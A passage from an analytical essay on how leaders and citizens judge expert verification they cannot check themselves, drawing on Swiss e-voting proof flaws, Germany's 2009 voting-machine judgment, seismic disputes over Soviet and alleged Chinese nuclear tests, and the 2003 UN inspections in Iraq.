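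The Chancellery believed three outsiders over the certifiers. The decision was easy because two other researchers, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, had independently found the same flaw, and Scytl and Swiss Post conceded it. Officials who couldn't follow the algebra could also understand the demonstration, in which four votes went in, a different four came out and the verifier accepted them. Trail of Bits later used the same kind of demonstration against Google's quantum proof. If a state's compliance proof came under similar attack, the state would have much stronger reasons than Swiss Post had to deny the flaw.

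Swiss Post argued that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and the help of several insiders. That was probably right, but it was a poor defence of the proofs because they were meant to catch insiders.

Later that month the researchers reported a flaw that also affected the code-sheet system already in use. The voter's computer had to prove that her encrypted vote matched the codes she would see. The program used Fiat and Shamir's method but left part of the statement out of the hash, so malicious software could choose that part afterwards and submit a meaningless vote while the voter saw all the right codes. Haines and colleagues also found that, even if the proofs were sound, the facts they established did not guarantee a valid vote.

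Swiss Post withdrew the system from the vote of 19 May. The company ruled out past manipulation because this would have produced meaningless votes that showed up at decryption, and the Federal Chancellery (2019) had no indication of manipulation. The Chancellery then hired some of the critics. Its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists reports by Teague and Pereira, by Haenni and two colleagues, and by a security firm. The reviewers found further weaknesses.

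### How online voting returned

In June 2019 the Federal Council announced in *e-Voting* (2019) that it would not make online voting a regular channel for the time being and that the trials needed a redesign. A steering committee of federal and cantonal officials spent the next year and a half planning the redesign. Its final report, the Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), concludes that the existing control and certification processes had missed the flaws and "were not effective enough".

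Under the old rules, cantons that wanted to use a system had to have an independent body examine it. The outside experts the committee consulted attached little importance to certificates. They wanted the federal government or an independent committee to commission people with the right expertise to examine the systems. They also wanted the code published without a confidentiality agreement, permanent rewards for finding flaws, and a greater variety of components, so that a defect in one would not necessarily defeat the whole check. The committee accepted the case for variety but scheduled a study first, and expected to introduce control components from a second manufacturer only about five years after the relaunch, if at all.

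The Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* report that new rules took effect in July 2022. The first federal examination had found the system much improved but still in need of further work, some of it substantial. The releases also report that in March 2023 the Federal Council licensed three cantons to resume trials that June, for a limited part of the electorate. Cantonal electoral authorities can check the proofs with a program that Swiss Post's *For the first time e-polling is completely verifiable* describes as open-source software developed by the company's own team.

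The most serious failure since then, which was unrelated to the proofs, came in March 2026, when officials in Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes. PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026) attributes this to the canton's handling of PIN-protected USB sticks and reports that Basel-Stadt suspended its trials until the end of the year.

The other cantons continued with online voting. Swissinfo's *Kanton Luzern darf elektronisches Abstimmen testen* (2026) reports that Lucerne received a new licence and that about 181,000 people, or 3.24 per cent of the Swiss electorate, could vote online that September. In July hackers tested the system again. Swiss Post confirmed six of their 85 reports and rated none critical, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). Five cantons are due to offer online voting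 on 29 November 2026, according to cash.ch's *Bei E-Voting wollen Post und Swisscom künftig zusammenarbeiten*.

### The German judgment

The German case concerned much simpler machines. In the 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only electronically and printed the totals at the end of the day. A federal technical institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, had tested samples, and the interior ministry had approved the machines. When members of the public asked to see the test reports, the ministry refused, citing Nedap's company secrets.

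Two voters challenged the election, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that using the voting machines had been unconstitutional, although nobody had shown that a machine had miscounted. The court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) requires that every citizen be able to follow and verify the central steps of an election "without any special prior technical knowledge".

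The judges reasoned that citizens hand power to the state through elections, and that every later act of government draws its authority from them. The state's own assurance that it ran an election properly therefore can't be enough. Citizens must be able to watch closely enough that "manipulation can be ruled out or corrected and unjustified suspicion can be refuted". The judges added that elections in a republic belong to the whole people, so monitoring them is every citizen's task.

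A more practical argument was that falsifying many paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, while one hidden change to the software can alter every vote on a machine. One faulty program can also affect every machine that runs it.

The court then held that expert approval could not make up for what citizens could not see, even together with seals, secure storage and criminal penalties. The institute had tested samples long before election day, and only specialists could assess its work. The judges thought that publishing the test reports and even the source code would contribute little, because only specialists could assess those too. This position is much stricter than the Swiss one. Publishing the code allowed outsiders to find the Swiss flaws, but the German judges would still have asked what an ordinary voter could check.

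The German judges did not ban electronic voting. A machine could, for example, print a paper record for the voter to inspect, and officials or interested citizens could count those records later. The judges said it "need not be decided here" whether other technical methods might also create trust based on verifiability.

That sentence leaves some room for cryptographic proofs, though probably not much. The Swiss code sheets come closest to what the judges wanted, because a voter can compare the codes herself. A proof of shuffle is harder to defend, because the court had said that a voter must not have to rely on a system working properly if she cannot inspect it personally. Supporters could argue that any citizen may run the verifier software, or ask a party or newspaper she trusts to run it, but she would still be relying on the program.

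The judges allowed limited exceptions where another constitutional interest justified them, such as postal voting, which takes place out of public view but helps more people to vote. They also let the 2005 election result stand because, as EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) notes, there was no evidence of errors. The court thus found the method unacceptable without finding the result wrong, and a government defending an accepted proof could easily overlook that distinction.

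### Does the German rule carry over to treaties?

The main argument for applying it is that the public bears the consequences of enforcement decisions. If a government imposes sanctions after a failed inspection, its citizens may lose trade and jobs, and if it uses force, some of them may die. If it lifts sanctions because a proof passed, they bear the risk that the rival was cheating. They can also vote the government out, and a legislature may refuse to approve the next treaty. A leader in this position needs to be able to refute unjustified suspicion as much as an election official does, and the German court rejected answers like "Our laboratory ran the verifier."

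The judges' argument about software is even stronger against a hostile state, which has far more money to spend on finding a flaw in shared verifier software than someone rigging a local election does.

But the rest of their reasoning is specific to elections. Voters can't leave the check to their government, because the check determines whether that government is entitled to govern. By contrast, a leader who acts on a treaty finding already holds office, and voters can judge her decision at the next election, provided they can trust the count.

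Treaty parties are also much better equipped than voters. A government can have its own cryptographers write a verifier and run it in secret on the day the proof arrives. The German court objected that experts had approved a sample machine long before the vote and that citizens could not examine what happened inside the machines on election day. A state that checks the actual file with its own software is in a much better position.

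The German rule, taken literally, would forbid far more than cryptographic proofs. Citizens already rely on specialists to say whether a building in a satellite photograph is a factory or a missile plant, and whether a radiation reading indicates plutonium. Few people would abandon arms control for that reason. The court accepted less public scrutiny to make voting easier, and keeping warhead designs secret seems at least as good a reason to do so.

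This reply works best for large states. In a treaty with a hundred members, a government with no one able to judge a cipher, like many of the national bodies in ISO, would depend on other people's experts nearly as much as the German voter did. The comparison with satellite images is also somewhat weak, because a layperson can look at a photograph, ask what a long building is for and notice if the answer changes, but she can't examine a proof file in this way.

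A more modest version of the rule would suit treaties better. Each government should be able to have the mathematics checked by people it chooses, who are free to publish what they find, but citizens need not be able to check it themselves. The Swiss ordinance gave the public a similar right, and Haines and colleagues credit it with exposing the flaws. They argue that without such a right, only people who want to exploit a flaw have a reason to look for one. Laypeople should also be able to follow the non-mathematical part, such as which sites the proof covers and who installed the sensors.

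The German requirement of a separate record is the hardest to meet. If people stop trusting a voting machine, they can count the paper. If Swiss officials had used the flawed shuffle in a real election, rerunning the verifier would not have shown them whether anyone had changed the votes. A treaty would need a fallback similar to the paper, perhaps sealed samples or a right to visit the site when a proof comes into doubt. Switzerland also limits how many people can vote online. Negotiators could limit their reliance on proofs in a similar way, by letting accepted proofs reduce routine inspections but requiring other evidence before anyone lifts major sanctions.

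## Seismic evidence in two disputes over nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections as a fallback for when instruments left doubt. They were trying to ban all nuclear tests, and seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, according to War on the Rocks. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

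In two later disputes, leaders had to act on seismic evidence they could not interpret themselves. The dispute in the 1980s was about the size of the Soviet Union's underground nuclear explosions, which everyone agreed were taking place. The dispute in 2026 is about whether a faint tremor in western China was an explosion.

### How a magnitude becomes a yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but it did not enter into force until 1990. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, attributes the delay to mutual distrust and allegations of cheating, and reports that each side conducted about 300 underground tests in the meantime.

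A seismologist calculates the magnitude of a distant explosion from the size of the first waves to arrive, with a correction for distance. Waves ten times as large raise the magnitude by one. To convert magnitude into yield, she fits a line to earlier explosions at the same site whose yields she knows. American seismologists knew the yields of many explosions in Nevada but very few at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, because the Soviet government kept them secret.

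They could not simply reuse the Nevada line. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in these waves, while Semipalatinsk stands on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. With the yield Y in kilotons, the commonly published formulas are

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

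Take a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives

log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.69, so Y ≈ 490 kilotons.

The Semipalatinsk formula gives

log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, so Y ≈ 158 kilotons.

On the first reading, Moscow has exceeded the treaty limit by a factor of more than three, and on the second by about 6 per cent, which is well within the error of the method. American officials in the 1980s corrected for the difference in rock, but many seismologists disagreed with them about how large the correction should be. Even an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the yield on the Semipalatinsk line by 36 per cent.

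### "Likely violation"

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, although it called the evidence ambiguous. The same year Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes, seismologists at Columbia University, published *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*. Surface waves travel through the outer layers of the Earth and lose much less energy to the hot mantle under Nevada, so they provided a separate check on the correction. Sykes and Cifuentes concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

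The administration replied that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test that looked like 150 kilotons might have been 300. That uncertainty justified wanting better measurements, but it was weak support for an accusation. If a state repeatedly tests just below the limit, and the errors fall evenly on both sides, nearly half of its compliant tests will seem to break the treaty. An analyst therefore has to look at the whole series of tests. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did so in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) and found the pattern consistent with a state observing the 150-kiloton limit.

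Some of the government's own experts had moved in the same direction. The *New York Times* reported in April 1986 that the CIA had changed its method of estimating Soviet yields, which lowered its estimates by about 20 per cent. In 1987 the administration nevertheless repeated the charge of a likely violation.

President Reagan couldn't have judged the correction for mantle rock himself. If he had applied Goldman's tests for choosing between experts, he would have found that both sides had an interest in the outcome. Some officials who made the charge opposed further limits on testing, and Sykes openly favoured a complete ban. The surface-wave results and the CIA's revision were better guides, since they came from different methods and from people with different employers.

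### Two explosions with foreign guests

The administration wanted to measure yields at the test site, with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled close to the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, and equipment at the surface records how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. A head of government can understand this method without knowing any seismology, but the host country must let foreign technicians work a few metres from a live nuclear device.

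Private scientists had already obtained some access. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near Semipalatinsk. Official talks on testing opened in November 1987, and the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment at the Moscow summit in May 1988.

The experiment consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides measured each explosion with instruments close to the bomb and with seismic recordings. They also exchanged data on five earlier tests at each site so that each side could calibrate its distant stations.

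Both governments treated the yields as confidential, but figures reached the press. In *Comparison of seismic and hydrodynamic yield determinations for the Soviet joint verification experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Göran Ekström compared the figures for the Soviet explosion with an estimate from distant seismic stations. The seismic and on-site figures agreed within about 10 per cent. This weakened the administration's case that seismology was too crude for the job, although a single explosion can't show how often a method goes wrong.

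The new explosion could not directly reveal the size of earlier ones, and Soviet engineers had chosen its yield knowing that Americans would be nearby. But because its yield was known, the explosion helped seismologists determine the disputed correction for Semipalatinsk, which they could then apply to their recordings of earlier tests.

The verification protocol that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990 allowed each side to measure the other's tests on site if their planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, inspect the rock at tests planned above 35 kilotons, and receive data from three seismic stations on the other's territory. The negotiators had kept both on-site and seismic measurement. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it entered into force in December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

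The order of events suggests that improved relations did more than the data to change the leaders' position. The main seismic arguments were public by 1984, and the CIA had lowered its estimates by 1986, yet the accusation continued. The leaders agreed to measure together only after Gorbachev had begun to open Soviet military sites to foreigners and the two countries had signed a December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that included inspections. The administration had told the Senate for years that it needed on-site measurements. Once its own technicians had made one, senators who distrusted seismologists or Moscow had evidence they could cite, which good relations alone couldn't have given them.

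### A magnitude of 2.75

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. It has 187 signatories but has never entered into force, because 44 particular states must ratify it first. Eight of them have not, including the United States and China, and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring network, which has 307 certified stations.

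On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of secret nuclear tests. The official text of his speech (DiNanno 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*) dates one test to 22 June 2020 but gives no seismic measurements. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests of "hundreds of tons" and had hidden its activities by decoupling. Decoupling means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves.

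His colleague Christopher Yeaw supplied figures on 17 February. On the day of the alleged test, a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The previous October, more than three months before his officials gave the date of the alleged test, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

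The formulas from the 1980s give a rough idea of how small the event was. If it was an ordinary explosion in rock like that at Semipalatinsk,

log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27, so Y ≈ 0.005 kilotons,

or about 5 tonnes of TNT. The Nevada formula gives about 36 tonnes. Seismologists fitted both lines to much larger explosions, so neither figure deserves much confidence. But the first lies within the range of 3 to 15 tonnes that NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, calculated for the event, according to Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*.

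### Robert Floyd's two statements

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded on the day of DiNanno's speech. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he said that the network could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more. It had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and more detailed analyses had not changed that finding.

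Eleven days later, once Yeaw had given a time, Floyd issued a second statement. The network had recorded two very small events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said the network's data alone could not establish their cause "with confidence" (CTBTO, 2026).

Osugi, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds it unclear why the organisation first reported nothing suggestive of an explosion and then reported two events of unknown cause. The statements are compatible if Floyd first meant that nothing had met the network's criteria for a nuclear test. But if nobody knew what caused the two events, nobody could rule out a small explosion, so the first statement sounded firmer than the evidence allowed. Supporters of China could cite the first statement to show that nothing had happened, and supporters of the United States could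 cite the second to show that something had.

Floyd publicly acknowledged the limits of his network. On 23 February, at the Geneva conference where DiNanno had spoken, he said that it could not determine the origin of everything it recorded, according to the published text, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026). In April he told reporters that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, Rudaw reports. The network's designers had aimed to detect tests of about one kiloton, and CTBTO says that later advances lowered this to about half a kiloton.

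Detecting a tremor is much easier than identifying its cause. By the Semipalatinsk formula, an ordinary 500-tonne explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and produce waves about thirty times as large as those of the 2020 event. Larger signals give seismologists far more data to compare. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022 resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

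### What outside analysts could establish

NORSAR found the same signal independently. Explosions push outwards in all directions, so they tend to produce strong compression waves and weaker shear waves. The 2020 signal showed this pattern, but *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes NORSAR's warning that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge. It has long experience in monitoring nuclear tests. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) notes that its director from 1977 to 1997 was also scientific secretary of the Group of Scientific Experts, the international body that did much of the technical preparation for the monitoring network.

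Even the location is in dispute. SWP puts the event beneath the Lop Nur test site, but according to Osugi, the coordinates Floyd published are more than a hundred kilometres from the site. NORSAR thought the location could not be determined precisely.

The twelve-second gap also has more than one possible explanation. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that collapses shortly afterwards, and SWP states that this is what happened. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) mentions the same possibility but adds that closely spaced jolts can also be earthquakes. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. If accurate, they would rule out the collapse explanation, but the signal was so weak that the error in each position may be larger than the distance between them.

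Decoupling makes the yield much less certain. The table shows the yields that would correspond to NORSAR's 3 to 15 tonnes if China had used various kinds of cavity. Liang takes the decoupling factors for cavities in rock and salt from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. The factor for tunnels comes from chemical explosions cited by Kitov (2026) in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*.

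| Setting of the explosion | Reduction in apparent yield | Implied true yield, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3 to 15 |
| Long cavity, like a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 600 |
| Salt dome, best result on record | 70 times | 210 to 1,050 |

SWP starts from a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes and multiplies it by 20 to 40, on the assumption that China muffled the explosion, to get 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This is close to circular, because the main reason to think that China muffled the explosion is the belief that it was nuclear. Without muffling, a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could account for the signal, as the analyst Christopher Wright told *Science*. SWP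 concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, and its advice that Germany should take the charge seriously doesn't depend on this calculation alone.

Kitov looked for events that the CTBTO's routine processing had missed. He used recordings of known events as templates and searched the data for similar wave shapes, a method that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. News reports had given him a date but no time, so he searched three days of data from a wide area around Lop Nur, using 76 templates. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. He did not identify any as a nuclear test. However, his computer produced the list and analysts have not yet reviewed it, so it doesn't rule out a Chinese test either. It does show that small tremors are not unusual in this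 region.

Other kinds of evidence might have helped. Kitov notes that gas from a nuclear explosion in hard rock can seep to the surface through cracks, but Osugi had seen no announcement that anybody had detected radioactive traces. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* notes that the State Department has raised concerns about Chinese activity at the site since 2019, but general concerns are not evidence of what happened there on a particular day. The United States may hold intercepted messages or other secret intelligence, which would explain Yeaw's confidence, but it has not said so. It is also still working to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, and set off chemical explosives underground for that purpose on 30 September 2026, The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)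 reports. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the method that China allegedly used.

### Who decides what happened

No international official has the power to rule on the American charge. Osugi explains that the treaty's Protocol leaves the final judgment on any event to the member states and does not provide for the organisation to calculate a yield. Floyd's staff collect and analyse the data, and each government then draws its own conclusion, though governments without seismologists have to rely on outside ones.

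The treaty does provide for further steps, including formal requests for clarification and on-site inspection, but none of them is available until it enters into force. Floyd therefore could not send inspectors like those who reported on Iraq in 2003. Inspectors could look for radioactive traces, and could measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface to find buried cavities. Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council, so governments would again be making a political judgment about how much doubt justifies a visit. An inspection now would also come more than six years after the event.

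The treaty encourages states to announce chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more in advance. Osugi suggests that China might have prevented suspicion by announcing such explosions. But if the 2020 event was a chemical blast of 5 or 10 tonnes, China would have had no reason to announce it.

Governments seem to have judged the charge largely by what they already thought of the country making it. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, reports that Yeaw himself acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the United States to seek a broad expression of concern at the conference, and were certain that the Non-Aligned states would not criticise China based on American claims.

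Floyd signed both February statements for the organisation in Vienna and then defended them in public. Nobody had that role in the 1980s, when each government relied on its own agencies and kept many of the numbers secret. Yet the older dispute was easier to resolve, because the signals were strong and both sides agreed that they came from nuclear explosions. The two governments could also set off another explosion and measure it together, whereas nobody can repeat an unexplained tremor. By signing, Floyd assured governments that somebody answerable had looked at the data, but he could not supply information that the data did not contain.

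Cryptography could add little because the network's stations already sign their recordings digitally, which prevents anyone from altering them unnoticed. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia studied this problem for seismic stations on a rival's territory and described it in *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988). The station's owner must be sure that the host has not changed the data, while the host must be able to read every message in case the station is also spying. A digital signature on an unencrypted message satisfies both. China and NORSAR disagreed with Yeaw about what had shaken the ground, but neither China's published denials nor NORSAR's doubts rested on any suggestion that someone had tampered with the Makanchi recording.

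Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia, told *Science* that records from more stations could settle the matter, and that Chinese seismologists surely have them. China's earthquake agency runs a large network that is mostly closed to outsiders. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department also complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from monitoring stations on its territory. If Beijing released its recordings now, Washington could accuse it of doctoring them. A cryptographic commitment to the data, published in June 2020, would have answered that objection, because China could then show that the data had not changed since. But China would have had to publish a commitment every day, starting long before any accusation.

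## Inspectors' reports on Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025

Robert Floyd had to sign his statements about Lop Nur without sending anyone to inspect the site. In Iraq in early 2003, UN inspectors could visit almost any building without notice, and two well-known officials reported their findings to the Security Council in person. If a named inspector can influence political leaders in a way that a proof could not, we should see that influence in this case.

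Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led UNMOVIC, the UN commission that dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dealt with nuclear weapons. Both men had trained as lawyers and depended on specialists for the chemistry and the centrifuge engineering. They vouched for work they could not have done themselves, like an adviser who reports that a proof is valid.

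### No weapons, and no account of them

Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the UN Security Council on 27 January that Iraq had let his teams into every site they asked to see, with one delay, but had not explained what had happened to its old weapons. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, while an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq had also resubmitted an old list of imports without the table that showed 650 kilograms of growth medium for bacteria. Someone had renumbered the pages, so Blix thought the omission looked deliberate. A foreign minister could understand both problems without knowing any chemistry.

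After more than 400 inspections, Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, reported that his teams had found no banned chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He warned the Council not to conclude that the missing weapons existed, but said he could not exclude it. The inspectors did find one clear breach, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which missile experts from several countries unanimously agreed could fly beyond the permitted 150 kilometres. By 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles under supervision. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, estimated that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not … years, nor weeks, but months".

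ElBaradei could be more definite because a nuclear weapons programme needs large plants and leaves radioactive traces, and his agency, the IAEA, was sampling Iraq's air and rivers for those traces. It had also removed Iraq's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium by 1994. In his January 2003 update, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme and asked for a few more months to provide credible assurance. On 7 March, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, he reported no "plausible indication" of a revival in an update published under the same title.

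Both men were open about weaknesses in their evidence. Blix's commission had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted its terms, and he doubted that anyone inside Iraq could speak free of pressure. ElBaradei expected difficulty tracing some high explosive that Iraq claimed to have used in mining.

### Powell's tapes and photographs

US Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Council on 5 February. A retired general respected in many countries, he staked his reputation on what he said as fully as Blix did, but other people could check less of his evidence. Blix told the Council that inspectors could report only evidence that they could "examine and present publicly", whereas Powell presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and the accounts of people he could not name. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting*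 (2003), he admitted that the photographs were hard for him to interpret and said he would explain what the specialists saw in them. His listeners were in much the same position as a leader whose adviser tells her that the software has accepted a proof.

Powell's audience could check a few things for themselves. In one recording, an officer at headquarters passed on an instruction to look for forbidden ammunition. In the translation on the screen, he told a colleague to "inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". When Powell repeated the conversation, he changed this to an order to "clear out" the areas and make sure that nothing was there, words that do not appear in the translation. The officer did ask his colleague to destroy the message, which was suspicious. But Iraq had promised the inspectors ten days earlier that it would search for more chemical warheads, so an order to inspect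 might have been part of that search.

Powell presented two photographs of a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq had cleaned it up before an inspection. Blix, who knew the site, replied nine days later that the photographs had been taken several weeks apart and that the reported movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

Powell's most alarming claim was that Iraq made biological weapons in at least seven mobile factories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. He relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer and said that three other sources corroborated the account. The engineer, whom intelligence agencies called Curveball, admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. American intelligence had warned in 2002 that one of the other sources, a former Iraqi major, was unreliable. Council members could not have learned of the fabrication or the warning from the presentation.

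On nuclear weapons, Powell pointed to aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether they were for rockets or for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. He argued, "just as an old army trooper", that nobody would keep tightening the specifications of a rocket that would blow up anyway. It was a good argument for a lay audience. The IAEA answered it with design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings. These showed that Iraqi engineers had copied the original measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987. The copies had worked badly, and successive committees had changed the specifications.

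The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, published its main findings in 2004. These can be compared with the inspectors' reports.

| Subject | Powell, 5 February | Inspectors, by 7 March | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile biological factories | At least seven | Food-testing laboratories and workshops, nothing banned | No evidence of any |
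| Chemical weapons | 100 to 500 tons of agent | Empty munitions, but large quantities unaccounted for | No stockpile, only some old munitions |
| Aluminium tubes | Probably for centrifuges | Probably for rockets | Probably for rockets |
| New missiles | Over the limit, with longer ranges planned | One type over the limit, destruction under way | Breach confirmed, longer-range designs not in production |
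| Old Scud-type missiles | Up to a few dozen hidden | Still an open question | No evidence that Iraq kept any after 1991 |

Powell was right that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded the range limit, as Iraq's own data and outside experts' calculations confirmed. He seems to have been wrong that Iraq still had Scuds, which could fly 650 to 900 kilometres. For that claim he cited reports from unnamed sources inside Iraq.

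### The Niger documents

Several governments had given the IAEA documents that appeared to show that Niger had sold uranium to Iraq. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* notes that the documents supported American and British allegations. The agency investigated in a way a head of government could follow.

1. It put the allegation to Iraq and Niger, which both denied it. Iraq explained that an official had visited Niger in February 1999, and suggested that this trip had started the story.
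2. It obtained letters from various offices of Niger's government.
3. It compared their form, layout, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents.
4. It asked outside experts for their opinion, and they agreed with its conclusion.

ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". Journalists soon reported that a letter dated October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could confirm this, just as anyone could see that the forged Swiss shuffle had replaced four votes with four different ones.

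Washington did not try to defend the documents, but Britain maintained that it had other intelligence about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium, and an official British review accepted this in 2004. President Bush had repeated the British claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address. In July 2003, three months after American troops entered Baghdad, the White House conceded that the claim should not have been in the speech.

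### Whose minds the reports changed

The undecided governments on the Council made the most use of the inspectors. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution to clear the way for war. The resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Bulgaria supported them, so they needed five more votes from among Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan.

On 5 February, Britain's foreign secretary called Powell's case powerful and authoritative, and Bulgaria's minister called the evidence compelling. Cameroon, Mexico and Pakistan thanked Powell for useful information but treated it as material for the inspectors to follow up. China, France and Russia did the same, and Russia's minister said that the inspectors "alone can say" how far Iraq was complying. None of these governments had to call Powell a liar, because they could say that the inspectors had not finished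 checking.

The sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March without a vote. France had threatened a veto, which alone would have defeated it, but Washington and London had also failed to secure nine votes, although several of the six governments badly wanted good relations with the United States. The inspectors' request for more time gave these governments a respectable reason to hold out. It is impossible to say how much the request influenced them, because most of their citizens opposed the war anyway. Many countries outside the Council took the same position. A United Nations summary of an open debate in February reports that a broad majority of 27 speakers wanted stronger inspections and opposed force.

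The reports' effect on public opinion is harder to judge. Millions of people marched against the war on 15 February, the day after Blix's second report, but the organisers had chosen the date months earlier. In the United States, Powell seems to have had more effect than either inspector, because people trusted him even though nobody could check his evidence. Gallup found that the share of Americans in favour of an invasion rose from 58 to 63 per cent after his speech, then fell to 59 per cent within two weeks.

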